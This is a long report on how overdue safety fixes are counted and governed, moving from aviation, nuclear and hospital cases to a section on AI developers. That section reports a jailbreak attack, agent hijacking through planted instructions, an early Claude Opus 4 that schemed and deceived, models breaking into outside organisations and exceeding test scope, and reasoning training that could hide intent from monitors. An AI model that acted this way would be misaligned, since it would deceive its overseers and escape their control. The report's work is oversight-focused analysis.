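Airliners often fly with some equipment out of order. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, approves each airline's minimum equipment list, which sets out the items that may be broken and the conditions for flying without them. Each item's category limits how long the airline can put off the repair.

| Category | Time limit, not counting the day of discovery |
|---|---|
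| A | The limit stated in the list for that item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

Staff at a nuclear plant set a repair's due date after they know about the fault and how inconvenient the repair will be, whereas an airline's repair limits are set before the fault occurs. The airline may be able to extend a category B or C limit once, but it must tell the FAA. If the defect is still there when the limit passes, the aircraft is not allowed to carry passengers.

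An airline that follows the rules should therefore have no overdue defects, so the number overdue is a poor indicator. An airline that repairs its category C defects in four days on average and one that takes nine and a half would both report none overdue, though the second has little time left if a spare part is missing. The average share of the time limit used, the number of open defects per aircraft and the number of extensions would be more informative.

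Fixed limits also tempt people to close a defect and record it again, which restarts the time limit. A mechanic might do this in good faith, because an intermittent fault can pass its test on the ground. An airline can detect the pattern by counting defects that recur in the same system on the same aircraft within, say, 15 days of a repair.

### Southwest's missed inspections

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory fuselage inspections for fatigue cracks on some of its Boeing 737s. The FAA later said that 46 aircraft had made 59,791 flights without the inspections, and another 1,451 after the airline discovered the lapse. Six of the 46 had cracks. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in March 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million a year later.

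An airline's computer can flag an inspection as overdue only if the inspection is on the schedule. Southwest appears to have left part of the required check off the schedule for these aircraft, so that part would not have shown as overdue even if it was never done. To find such an omission, an auditor has to start from the FAA's orders and check that each has a matching task for every aircraft it covers.

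The uninspected aircraft also kept flying after Southwest had reported the lapse. Airlines could avoid a penalty by voluntarily disclosing a violation, but only if they had stopped it. An FAA supervisor accepted Southwest's disclosure anyway, and the flights continued for more than a week while the FAA's records suggested the problem was over.

The regulator's own backlog would have been more useful. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2008 that FAA inspectors had not completed 21 key inspections of Southwest for at least five years. They had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with mandatory safety orders, the system that failed, since 1999. The overdue work pointed to the right part of the airline, but the count alone could not have shown that the fuselages had cracks. The inspector general wanted the FAA to track overdue inspections nationally, which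 would also show whether Southwest was unusual.

### Boeing's 2024 indicators

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing was already under close scrutiny over the MAX software change behind two earlier crashes. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so that others could repair nearby rivets, then reinstalled it without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal, so nobody inspected the reinstallation.

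The FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month and gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for improving quality. The plan that Boeing submitted in May 2024 included six indicators:

- the share of employees who had demonstrated that they could do their jobs
- hours spent correcting faults in parts that should have been sound on arrival
- shortages of parts from suppliers
- hours of rework on each aircraft in final assembly
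- unfinished jobs that remained when an aircraft left the factory
- quality faults around the point when an aircraft was ready for its airworthiness certificate

Two of these, travelled work and rework hours, closely resemble a maintenance backlog. When a part is missing or faulty, workers may move the aircraft down the line and finish the job later, out of sequence, which Boeing calls travelled work. They may then have to remove a part that another team has already installed. The missing bolts resulted from this kind of job. Counting travelled work and rework hours would not have revealed the missing bolts, but a high count means many more chances for such a mistake.

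Each indicator has thresholds that trigger corrective action if the numbers get worse. Boeing's public summary names the indicators but not the threshold values, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the thresholds are. In July 2025 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that five of the six indicators were where they needed to be and that rework hours still needed to improve. In October the FAA allowed Boeing to raise production to 42 aircraft a month, after FAA inspectors had reviewed the production lines.

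This link between indicators and permission is stronger than anything in the NRC's handling of backlogs. Boeing loses revenue while the numbers are bad, and cannot just argue to the regulator that its culture has improved. But the link also gives managers a reason to want good numbers, and rework hours fall whether workers make fewer mistakes or inspectors find fewer of them. The FAA's decision to inspect the factory as well was therefore essential. The agency could also compare rework hours with the number of faults that airlines find after delivery. If both fall, the improvement is probably real.

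### Evidence from nuclear plants and offshore oil

Individual cases like Davis-Besse cannot show how often a bad backlog leads to trouble. That requires comparing many sites, including those where nothing went wrong. The largest nuclear study of this kind, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), measured safety culture rather than backlogs. It used a 2010 survey of workers at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of the total. Of the 6,333 workers invited, 2,876 gave usable answers. One survey statement was that the station rewards people for reporting safety problems. The researchers, who worked for the NRC and the industry's own safety institute, compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance in the same year and the next.

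Some results in the table are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative correlation here means that sites with better scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings blamed on poor detection or correction of problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
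| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Rate of human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff injury rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The study's closest measure of the corrective action programme is the number of findings about detecting and correcting problems. Sites where workers rated the culture more highly had fewer of these findings in both years. The 2011 correlation of −0.27 is modest, with the survey accounting for about 7% of the variation between sites. It is also imprecise because there were only 63 sites (95% confidence interval about −0.49 to −0.02).

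The 2010 figures are weak evidence that the survey predicts performance. Workers answered it between June and August, so some already knew about shutdowns earlier that year, which may have lowered their scores. The 2011 figures avoid that problem, but Morrow and colleagues did not adjust them for how the sites had performed in 2010. A site that was badly run in both years would contribute to the correlation even if the survey added no information beyond its record.

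The results were weaker still when Morrow and colleagues used the nine parts of the survey together to predict performance. For unplanned shutdowns in 2011, the nine parts explained 20% of the differences between sites, but only 6% after a standard correction for using so many predictors on so few sites. For safety complaints, the corrected figure was higher, at 39%. They describe their findings as exploratory and say they cannot establish cause.

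The injury rate was not significantly related to the overall score in either year. That is a reason not to judge a plant's risk of a major accident by its injury rate, as companies sometimes do.

Evidence from other industries is somewhat stronger, though it too concerns culture. An older research survey for the NRC found that a link between culture and operational safety was easier to demonstrate in chemical plants than in nuclear ones. Morrow and colleagues cite pooled analyses from a range of industries that put the correlation between culture and accidents or injuries at −0.22 to −0.39. An earlier study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations found correlations in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant.

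Offshore oil also has the best-known case of a long maintenance backlog before a disaster. In September 2009, a BP audit of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon found 390 overdue maintenance jobs, totaling more than 3,500 hours of work. Seven months later the well blew out, killing 11 people. The backlog may have contributed, but investigators blamed the blowout mainly on a failed cement seal and a pressure test that the crew misread. Poor maintenance may have mattered more in the failure of the blowout preventer, the device that should have sealed the well, because one of its control systems had a weak battery. Without the same count for rigs that had no accident, one cannot tell whether 390 was unusual.

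Norway could provide that comparison. Its offshore safety regulator records gas leaks and collects operators' figures on overdue maintenance hours, with safety-critical equipment counted separately. A fair test would compare each installation's overdue safety-critical hours at the start of a year with its leaks during that year, after allowing for its leaks the year before. The test would need about 105 installations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27, like that between culture and shutdowns in 2011. With 13 installations, it would have that chance only if the true correlation were about 0.7 or stronger.

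## Overdue safety fixes at AI developers

Inspectors can count what is overdue at a nuclear plant because the plant keeps its fault reports in one programme. An AI developer's corrective actions come from at least six places, and different teams may keep separate lists, which could make overdue actions harder to count.

| Where the item comes from | Example | Why it is hard to count |
|---|---|---|
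| The developer's own red team | A model gives dangerous instructions when a user spreads the request over several messages | Ten successful prompts may show one weakness or ten |
| Jailbreak reports from users and researchers | A published prompt gets past the safeguards | Many people report the same attack |
| External evaluators' recommendations | Repeat a test on the final checkpoint | The developer may disagree and decline |
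| Incident reviews | Cut test environments off from the internet | One incident can produce dozens of tasks |
| Audits | Staff skipped a required sign-off | The remedy is a change of habit, which has no obvious end date |
| Promises in the safety framework | The company has yet to build a monitoring system it described | The promise often has no due date |

Safeguards that a developer has promised in its safety framework but not built are the easiest items to leave out of a list of overdue fixes, because they look like plans and nobody files fault reports for them. But readers of the framework may assume these safeguards already work.

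### What developers have disclosed

The largest public figure comes from Anthropic, which moved staff to security work while it delayed its next model in 2026. Reuters reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei as calling this "representative of what AI-driven vulnerability discovery is finding across the industry".

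The figure comes without the issues' ages or severities. If Anthropic fixed all the issues in November, it closed 600 a day, which suggests that many were small or that software fixed many of them. The total also leaves out issues that remain open. Anthropic might have found 19,000 issues and have 1,000 left, or found 60,000 and have 42,000 left. The issues are faults in computer systems, so the number is little evidence of how the models behave.

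Anthropic gives more detail about flaws in other people's software. It uses its models to scan open-source programs and publishes a count for each stage. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had been able to check only about 6,000. By 2 November the total had reached 37,966, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. A separate ledger listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed and 217 as fixed.

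Four weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches, with total disclosures still at 5,087. The two reports may define a fix differently, since 412 repairs in four weeks with no new disclosures would be odd. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* reported that a serious bug takes about two weeks to patch on average, when maintainers had patched only 97. Such an average normally covers only finished repairs, so it omits the bugs that have waited longest.

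Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to make these repairs, so Anthropic cannot control how quickly they are made. It does control its own systems, and could report on them using the same stages, adding severity and age. These totals would be of little use to an attacker.

In August 2026, OpenAI published an update on the research workloads it had paused after the Hugging Face breach. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI had reduced standing privileges (permissions that stay switched on when nobody needs them) and removed some shared services that might be vulnerable, but was still improving its security logs. Help Net Security also reports that some work on Astra already met the new standard, while Infosecurity Magazine says that Astra workloads remained paused until they were fully migrated. A dated list marking each workload as paused or cleared would have settled which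 account was right.

Anthropic took similar steps after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed when OODA Loop summarised the announcement, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring tools. A pause like this puts pressure on the company even without a due date, because it loses research time every day the fix is late. When the fault is in a released product, most of the harm from a delay falls on users.

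The public record also covers the promises AI companies make in their safety frameworks. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how much of those frameworks they had put into practice.

| Company | Answer | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress | None |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | No missing parts listed |
| Meta | Substantially implemented | No missing parts listed |
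| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented | Covers what the policy and "the risks we have detected" require |
| Z.ai | No published framework | None |

Companies that chose "substantially" on the form were asked to name the missing parts and say when they would finish them. Anthropic and Meta did neither in their published answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether any missing part is late. Google DeepMind's wording seems to exclude safeguards for dangers it has not yet detected. This may be reasonable, but it makes the company's answer of "fully" a weaker claim than it appears.

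OpenAI's answer looks the worst of the four companies with a framework, though it may only be the most candid. A company with a short, vague framework can finish implementing it quickly. Counting the separate promises would be more useful. A company might report that its framework contains 40 promises, of which 34 are in operation, four are late and two are not yet due.

### Three findings from report to fix

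In July 2025, according to LLMBase, US government testers at CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. They combined these with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it received the report immediately and fixed the problem within one business day. It made this public on 12 September, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

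A one-day fix is impressive. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has also said that the two developers' posts describe concrete security improvements that resulted from CAISI's work, which gives the developers' accounts some support from the evaluator's side. But the attack needed both the software flaws and a way to hijack the agent. Repairing the two flaws could have stopped the attack while leaving the agent open to hijacking by another route, and a record that showed only "closed in one day" would not include that remaining risk.

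Experts at UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, The Decoder reports. This single method worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. UK AISI tried to check the result but could not because of a configuration problem, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On 24 April, OpenAI added more information about its safeguards to the OpenAI (2026) system card. The right status for this item would be "fixed, not verified", which a simple count of open and closed items does not include.

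Two months later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the security company Penligent, which cites the model's system card, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, and UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI could have recorded each reported jailbreak as fixed before release, and someone with the same skills and a few hours would probably still have found another.

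Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, inside or outside the company, because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published this advice in the system card on 22 May 2025, the day it released the model, and said it had since fixed a fault in the early version. In one sense Anthropic followed the advice, since it released a later version, but that version could still have had the behaviour that worried Apollo. Repeating Apollo's tests on the released version would have given the best evidence that the behaviour was gone.

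Evaluators sometimes report on earlier findings. In March 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic had patched some of the weaknesses METR had found in the company's monitoring of AI agents, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. "Some" might mean two or nine out of ten. An evaluator could give the number without revealing how any of the attacks worked.

### Due dates and blocked launches

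Airlines know before a part breaks how long they may postpone its repair. AI developers could set their limits in advance too, so that a launch date does not influence how urgent a fault seems. The table shows one possible scheme. It sets separate deadlines for containing a problem and repairing it, because staff can often contain it, for example by switching off a tool, long before they can repair it.

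| Class | Example | Contain within | Fix within | Effect on a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent can escape its test environment, or one jailbreak unlocks every kind of dangerous request | 24 hours | 14 days | Blocks it while open |
| High | A monitor misses a known form of sabotage | 3 days | 30 days | Blocks it once overdue |
| Moderate | A jailbreak works occasionally and gives little useful help | No limit | 90 days | Blocks it if five or more weaken the same safeguard |
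| Low | A test record lacks a date | No limit | 180 days | None |

The 24-hour limit resembles Anthropic's advice to other companies. *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and fixing other vulnerabilities within days. It also suggests starting with the KEV list of flaws that attackers already exploit, then fixing those most likely to be exploited in the next 30 days. Jailbreaks should be prioritized the same way. One posted on a public forum is more urgent than one known only to an evaluator, so a jailbreak may have to move up a class when somebody publishes it.

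The company must also decide when the deadline for a fix starts to run. On 3 August 2026 UK AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope in a test that began on 25 July. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could not have responded before it was told, so its deadline should run from 3 August. The time since the event is still worth recording, because it measures how long the problem went unaddressed. OpenAI says it aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but acknowledging a report does not fix the problem.

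A blocking rule has to specify which items count against which launch. An unfixed fault in the company's payroll system should not delay a model, but a gap in the monitoring that covers all its agents should. The rule also has to define a launch. Anthropic's pause on general releases applies to some of its frontier models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. If a block covers new models but not updates, a company can keep releasing more capable versions while the block is in force.

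Blocking every launch that has an unfixed critical fault can make users less safe. If the current model has three critical jailbreaks and its replacement has one, blocking the replacement would leave people using the worse model. An exception makes sense here, as long as the company withdraws the old model at the same time and contains the remaining fault. Someone who is not responsible for the launch date should approve the exception and report it to the board.

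Blocking launches over critical faults gives staff a reason to rate a critical fault as "high" in the week before a launch. The company should report every downgrade in the month before a launch, along with the reason and who approved it. A low number of downgrades proves little on its own, because staff could have chosen the lower rating from the start. An outside evaluator could rate a sample of new faults without seeing the company's ratings, then compare the two sets.

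A fix for a critical fault should not count as closed until someone other than the person who made it has tested it, preferably whoever found the fault. If UK AISI reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak before the launch decision, this rule would have required OpenAI to hold back the model, or at least its cyber abilities, until an independent tester had examined the final safeguards. That might have delayed the release by several days over what may have been a minor configuration error, but it would also have given OpenAI a strong reason to correct the error quickly.

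### Faults that come back

Fixing faults in AI models is less predictable than fixing mechanical ones, and some faults have no known fix. Developers can block particular jailbreaks, for example, but nobody has shown how to make a general-purpose model immune to all of them. If a company sets an ordinary due date for fixing such a weakness, it will either leave the fix overdue indefinitely or keep extending the date.

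Listing problems that developers don't know how to fix under a separate status, "no known fix", would be more honest. Each item would need an interim protection, such as restricting who can use the model for cyber work, and a date for reviewing whether that protection still works. Developers could otherwise use the status for anything difficult, so an evaluator should confirm that no reasonable fix exists, and the board should see how many items have this status and for how long.

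In 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that during training it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some models it later released. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes this reasoning, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else. OpenAI corrected the training process and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. The correction protects later models but does not change the released ones. A good record of safety fixes would therefore list the training process and the affected models separately, and only the process entry could close once the engineers finished the correction.

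When a company replaces a model and retires the old one, it no longer has to fix the old model's jailbreaks. But staff should close those items only when nobody inside or outside the company can use the old model and the same attacks have failed on its successor. Otherwise, the company could clear its backlog by launching a model under a new name.

Further training can also undo earlier fixes. Suppose a company has fixed 200 jailbreaks and each has an independent 2% chance of working again on the next model. On average four would return, and the chance that at least one returns is 98%. The company can easily catch most of these by saving every jailbreak it has fixed and rerunning them all on each new checkpoint.

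That collection does not contain attacks that people have yet to invent. A patch may stop a jailbreak in English but fail when somebody translates the prompt into Welsh. A fair test for closing an item therefore needs variants that the engineers have not seen. If the patched model blocks the original prompt but 12 of 50 new variants succeed, the company has lowered the risk without removing it, and the item should stay open. Testers can also record how long they take to find each new universal jailbreak. If it takes six hours on one model and six hours on the next, the patches have not made the system much harder to break.

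According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic applied its judgement of sabotage risk to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and to future models within a stated scope. To handle changes of model, a closed safety fix could similarly have a scope that lists the models, tools and kinds of user for which it has passed its tests. A launch outside that scope would automatically reopen the item.

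### A monthly report for the board

A board does not need to read every ticket. The table below shows the minimum the imaginary company could report to its board each month. "Lower" combines the moderate and low classes.

| | Critical | High | Lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open at the start of the month | 2 | 18 | 140 | 160 |
| New | 3 | 12 | 65 | 80 |
| Reopened after a fix failed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
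| Closed | 4 | 10 | 76 | 90 |
| Open at the end of the month | 1 | 22 | 133 | 156 |
| Open items past due | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Open items with no known fix | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Due dates extended during the month | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Age of the oldest open item, in days | 9 | 210 | 400 | 400 |
| Closures an independent tester checked | 4 | 6 | 15 | 25 |

The backlog fell from 160 to 156 items, but the number of high-severity items rose from 18 to 22. Neither number measures risk directly, since one of the 22 could be worse than the other 21 combined. The board should therefore get a sentence on each critical item and on the oldest high-severity one.

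The number of new items is the hardest figure to interpret. Twelve high-severity reports in a month could mean that the models are getting worse, that a new scanner is finding old faults, or that employees have become more willing to report them. The company should note any change in how it looks for faults, and a fall to zero would need as much scrutiny as a rise.

Like Anthropic's 18,000 fixes, the 90 closures show little more than that people are working. Staff can raise the number by closing easy items first, which seems to have happened here, since they closed more lower-class items than they received but fewer high-class ones.

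The number of reopened items includes only the failed repairs that someone retested. If independent testers also checked 25 closed items the previous month, and all six reopened items were among them, 24% of the checked repairs had failed. The unchecked repairs might have failed at least as often. When the number of reopened items rises, a board should first find out whether testers checked more repairs, because the rise may then be good news.

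Of all open items, 10% are past due, compared with 32% of those in the high class. Extensions lower the overdue share. If all five high items with new dates would otherwise have been overdue, the high-class share would be 55%. The count does not show whether the extensions were justified, so the board should see the reasons for those in the critical and high classes. Extensions do not change the reported age of open items. The oldest high item has been open for 210 days, seven times the 30-day limit, though it may be one of the four with no known fix.

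Those four items show the board which dangers the company has decided to accept for now. They do not show whether the temporary protections work, so someone should test the protections on the same schedule as the repairs. The last line shows that independent testers examined every critical closure but only 28% of all closures. A tester who only repeats the original attack will pass a repair that a new variant could defeat.

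Below the table, the report should list every launch that went ahead with a blocking item open, who approved it and when the exception ends. If the company gave all its staff a new agent while two high-severity monitoring faults were overdue, the board could ask the approver why the launch could not wait. If the same two faults appeared under another launch the following month, the board would have a reason to stop granting exceptions until engineers had fixed them.

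## What hospital data show about compliance and outcomes

Medicine offers the best test of whether process numbers predict outcomes, because thousands of hospitals report both how often staff carried out a step and how many patients died. Nearly all acute hospitals in the United States have taken part in such reporting since 2004, according to *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, publishes the figures on its Hospital Compare website and links hospitals' yearly payment increases to reporting.

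Heart attacks are especially useful for this purpose because they are common, doctors can identify them reliably, and many patients die. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, a study of English hospitals, gives a 30-day death rate of 11.7% for emergency heart-attack patients in 2008, compared with 0.20% for planned hip replacements. It also argues that hospitals cannot manipulate death rates the way they can manipulate waiting times. The nuclear researchers, by contrast, compared 63 sites and had no serious accidents to count.

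### Heart-attack treatment

The early measures covered treatments that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin on arrival and beta blockers, which reduce the strain on the heart. *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) compared the 2002–2003 scores of 962 hospitals with their death rates within 30 days, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Hospitals with better scores had somewhat lower death rates, but the measures together explained only 6.0% of the variation in death rates between hospitals.

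That 6% is close to the share of variation in reactor shutdowns that the safety-culture survey explained, but the estimate is much more reliable because it comes from 962 hospitals. Luck and patient differences that the adjustment missed explain some of the other 94%. The rest presumably reflects differences in care that nobody measured.

In *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (2006), Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow of the University of Pennsylvania used data on 3,657 hospitals to compare those at the 75th percentile on the heart-attack measures with those at the 25th. The death rate at the better-scoring hospitals was 0.6 percentage points lower within 30 days and 1.2 points lower within a year. For heart failure, the gaps were no more than 0.2 points.

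Ashish Jha and colleagues at Harvard reported results that look stronger than Werner and Bradlow's, but much of the difference comes from how the two teams expressed them. According to the Commonwealth Fund (2007), a health-research foundation, high performance on the same measures was associated with 7% to 15% lower odds of death for each of three conditions. If 15% of patients die, 7% lower odds correspond to a death rate of 14.1%, and 15% lower odds to a rate of 13.0%. These gaps of one or two percentage points are not far from those Werner and Bradlow found.

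Werner, Bradlow and Asch then asked why the scores predicted deaths. Hospitals with high scores could have fewer deaths because the measured treatments save lives, or because well-run hospitals do many things well, including giving those treatments. The team used trials of each treatment to calculate how large the gap in deaths between high- and low-scoring hospitals should be if only the treatments mattered. For most of the heart-attack measures, the actual gap was three times as large.

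Most of the measures' predictive power therefore came from things they did not measure. This matters little to a patient choosing a hospital but a great deal to a manager trying to improve one. If a low-scoring hospital raised its scores and changed nothing else, it could expect to close about 0.4 points of the 1.2-point gap at one year, or roughly a third. Its score would also become a worse guide to its general quality, because the rest of its care would not have improved.

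### Preventing infections after surgery

In 2006 the Surgical Care Improvement Project, a national programme, began promoting a short list of precautions against infection, such as giving an antibiotic within an hour before the first cut and stopping it within a day. Jonah Stulberg and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University studied 405,720 stays at 398 hospitals and found that no individual precaution was associated with significantly fewer infections.

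A combined measure, which counted a patient as properly treated only if staff had taken every precaution that applied, was more closely associated with infections than the individual rates were. Patients who met this standard had 6.8 infections per 1,000 stays, compared with 14.2 for those who did not, but after adjustment for other differences their odds of infection were only 15% lower. A reduction of that size would lower the higher rate from 14.2 to about 12.1, so most of the raw gap probably came from other differences between the patients or their hospitals. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, Stulberg's team concluded that the individual rates "do not fulfill their stated purpose" of pointing patients to good hospitals.

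The combined measure's advantage may come partly from magnifying small differences between hospitals. Suppose that one hospital takes each of six precautions 95% of the time and another takes each of them 99% of the time. They differ by only four points on any one precaution, but if lapses are independent, the first hospital takes all six for 74% of its patients and the second for 94%, a gap of 20 points. The combined measure may also identify teams that work reliably in general. In its announcement of the study, Case Western Reserve University suggested that the surgical team's skill and a general culture of quality were likely to matter at least as much as the precautions.

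Medicare data gave a more discouraging result. *Hospital Process Compliance and Surgical Outcomes in Medicare Beneficiaries* covers six kinds of high-risk operation at 2,000 hospitals in 2005 and 2006. Compliance ranged from 53.7% at the low-scoring hospitals to 91.4% at the high-scoring ones. Yet high-scoring hospitals did no better than middling ones on deaths, infections or blood clots, and low-scoring hospitals did no worse. For infections, the odds ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.13.

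Complication rates may have shown no difference partly because the researchers identified complications from insurance claims, which often omit infections. But claims record deaths accurately, and death rates did not differ either. Few surgical patients die because of a late antibiotic, so even perfect compliance would have had little effect on the death rate.

Improving compliance seems to help more where it starts low. *Clean Cut (adaptive, multimodal surgical infection prevention programme) for low‐resource settings* reports that surgical teams met an average of 2.9 of six infection-control standards before the programme and 4.5 after it. The infection rate fell from 7.4% to 5.8%, which could have been chance, but after adjustment for the type of operation and other factors the risk was 35% lower. Operations that met at least three standards had a 46% lower risk of infection than those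 that met fewer. Both risk estimates have wide margins of error.

### Door-to-balloon time

In the most dangerous of the common types of heart attack, a clot completely blocks an artery. A cardiologist can reopen the artery by threading a thin tube through the blood vessels and inflating a small balloon at the blockage. Door-to-balloon time is the number of minutes from the patient's arrival at the hospital to the balloon's inflation, and the US target is 90 minutes. It is the hospital measure most like days of testing, because both count elapsed time against a published target, although a shorter door-to-balloon time is better.

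Doctors had good reason to choose this measure. In *Effect of Door-to-Balloon Time on Mortality*, 3.0% of patients treated within 90 minutes died in hospital. The death rate rose with each additional half hour, reaching 7.4% among patients who waited more than 150 minutes. After adjustment for the patients' condition, waiting more than 90 minutes was associated with 42% higher odds of death.

A national effort sped up treatment, but the death rate hardly changed. *Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality among Patients Undergoing Primary PCI* (Menees, Peterson and colleagues, 2013) covers 96,738 cases at 515 hospitals from 2005 to 2009. The median door-to-balloon time fell from 83 minutes to 67, and the share of patients treated within 90 minutes rose from 59.7% to 83.1%. The adjusted in-hospital death rate went from 5.0% to 4.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths did not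 fall in the highest-risk groups either, including people over 75.

Boyle (2013), a cardiologist who reviewed the study in *Shorter Door-to-Balloon Times*, suggested that the gains might be running out. The heart muscle starts to die when the artery closes, which may be hours before the patient reaches hospital, so a few minutes saved there are a small part of the total delay. Hospitals' times and results were also becoming public during those years, and Boyle raised the possibility that doctors worried about their figures did not offer the procedure to some of the sickest patients. Menees and his colleague Hitinder Gurm proposed moving away from the measure, according to a debate on a blog run by the journal NEJM.

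The cardiologist Brahmajee Nallamothu and colleagues replied in *The Lancet*. He told Ryan (2014) that the question mattered because hospitals, national campaigns and CMS all relied on the measure. His team analysed 150,116 procedures at 423 hospitals from 2005 to 2011. The median time fell from 86 minutes to 63, while adjusted deaths in hospital rose from 4.7% to 5.3%, a borderline significant increase. Within that period, however, patients treated faster were consistently less likely to die. Each ten minutes saved was associated with 8% lower odds of death in hospital.

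Both findings can be true because the mix of patients changed. The number of people receiving the procedure at those hospitals grew by 55%, and the additional patients seem to have been at higher risk.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 900, of whom 3% die | 850, of whom 2.7% die |
| Very ill patients | 100, of whom 20% die | 150, of whom 18% die |
| Total deaths | 47 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |

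Faster treatment has cut the risk of death by a tenth for both groups, but the overall death rate has risen from 4.7% to 5.0%. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only if the hospital's records show which patients are very ill.

Nallamothu's estimate also makes the earlier result less surprising. If saving ten minutes lowers the odds of death by 8%, the 16 minutes saved in Menees's study should have cut the death rate from 5.0% to about 4.4%, but it fell only to 4.7%. With roughly 24,000 patients a year, chance alone could shift the difference between two years by about 0.4 points in either direction, so even this large national study could not rule out the benefit expected from such a modest improvement.

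But the 8% may be too high because of confounding by indication. Doctors treat patients differently depending on how ill they are, so a difference in outcomes may partly reflect the illness rather than the treatment. If a patient's heart stops on arrival, staff have to restart it before they can open the artery. That patient will have a long door-to-balloon time and a high chance of dying, even if the delay did no harm. JournalFeed's *Do STEMI Time Goals Impact Mortality?* makes this criticism of a later study, noting that patients with complications were more likely to receive delayed care. Cardiovascular Business reports an analysis of delays that hospitals attributed to the patient, in which the extra risk came mostly from other diseases and a more dangerous condition on arrival.

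The American College of Cardiology's *STEMI Treatment Delays Persist, Associated With Worse Outcomes* (2025) summarises the latest large American study, which covered 73,826 patients at 503 hospitals from 2020 to 2022. The study measured treatment time from the patient's first contact with medical staff, which may be in an ambulance. Among patients who went directly to a hospital that could perform the procedure, those who missed the 90-minute target had 2.21 times the odds of dying compared with those who met it. But patients at low-performing hospitals had only 1.16 times the odds of dying compared with those at high-performing ones.

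Suppose, using invented shares, that the low-performing hospitals missed the target for 60% of patients and the high-performing ones for 20%. If missing the target itself multiplied a patient's risk of death by 2.21, the death rate at the low-performing hospitals should have been about 39% higher. Multiplying the risk by about 1.4 would be enough to produce the observed 16% difference. A smaller effect than 2.21 is plausible because patients mostly go to a nearby hospital, so illness distorts a comparison between hospitals less than one between patients in the same hospital.

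Trends over time can also exaggerate the benefit. In the registry behind *Treatment Time And In-hospital Mortality Among Patients With St-segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (2022), the median time to treatment rose from 86 minutes in spring 2018 to 91 in early 2021, while deaths in hospital rose from 5.6% to 8.7%, The Hospitalist reports. At Nallamothu's rate, five extra minutes would have raised deaths only to about 5.8%. The first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which fell in this period, probably explains much more of the rise. In South Korea, *The Korea Acute Myocardial Infarction Registry* reports that the median fell from 72 minutes to 60 between 2008 and 2018 and that deaths within a year fell by about 39%, but attributes part of the drop in deaths to general trends and milder cases.

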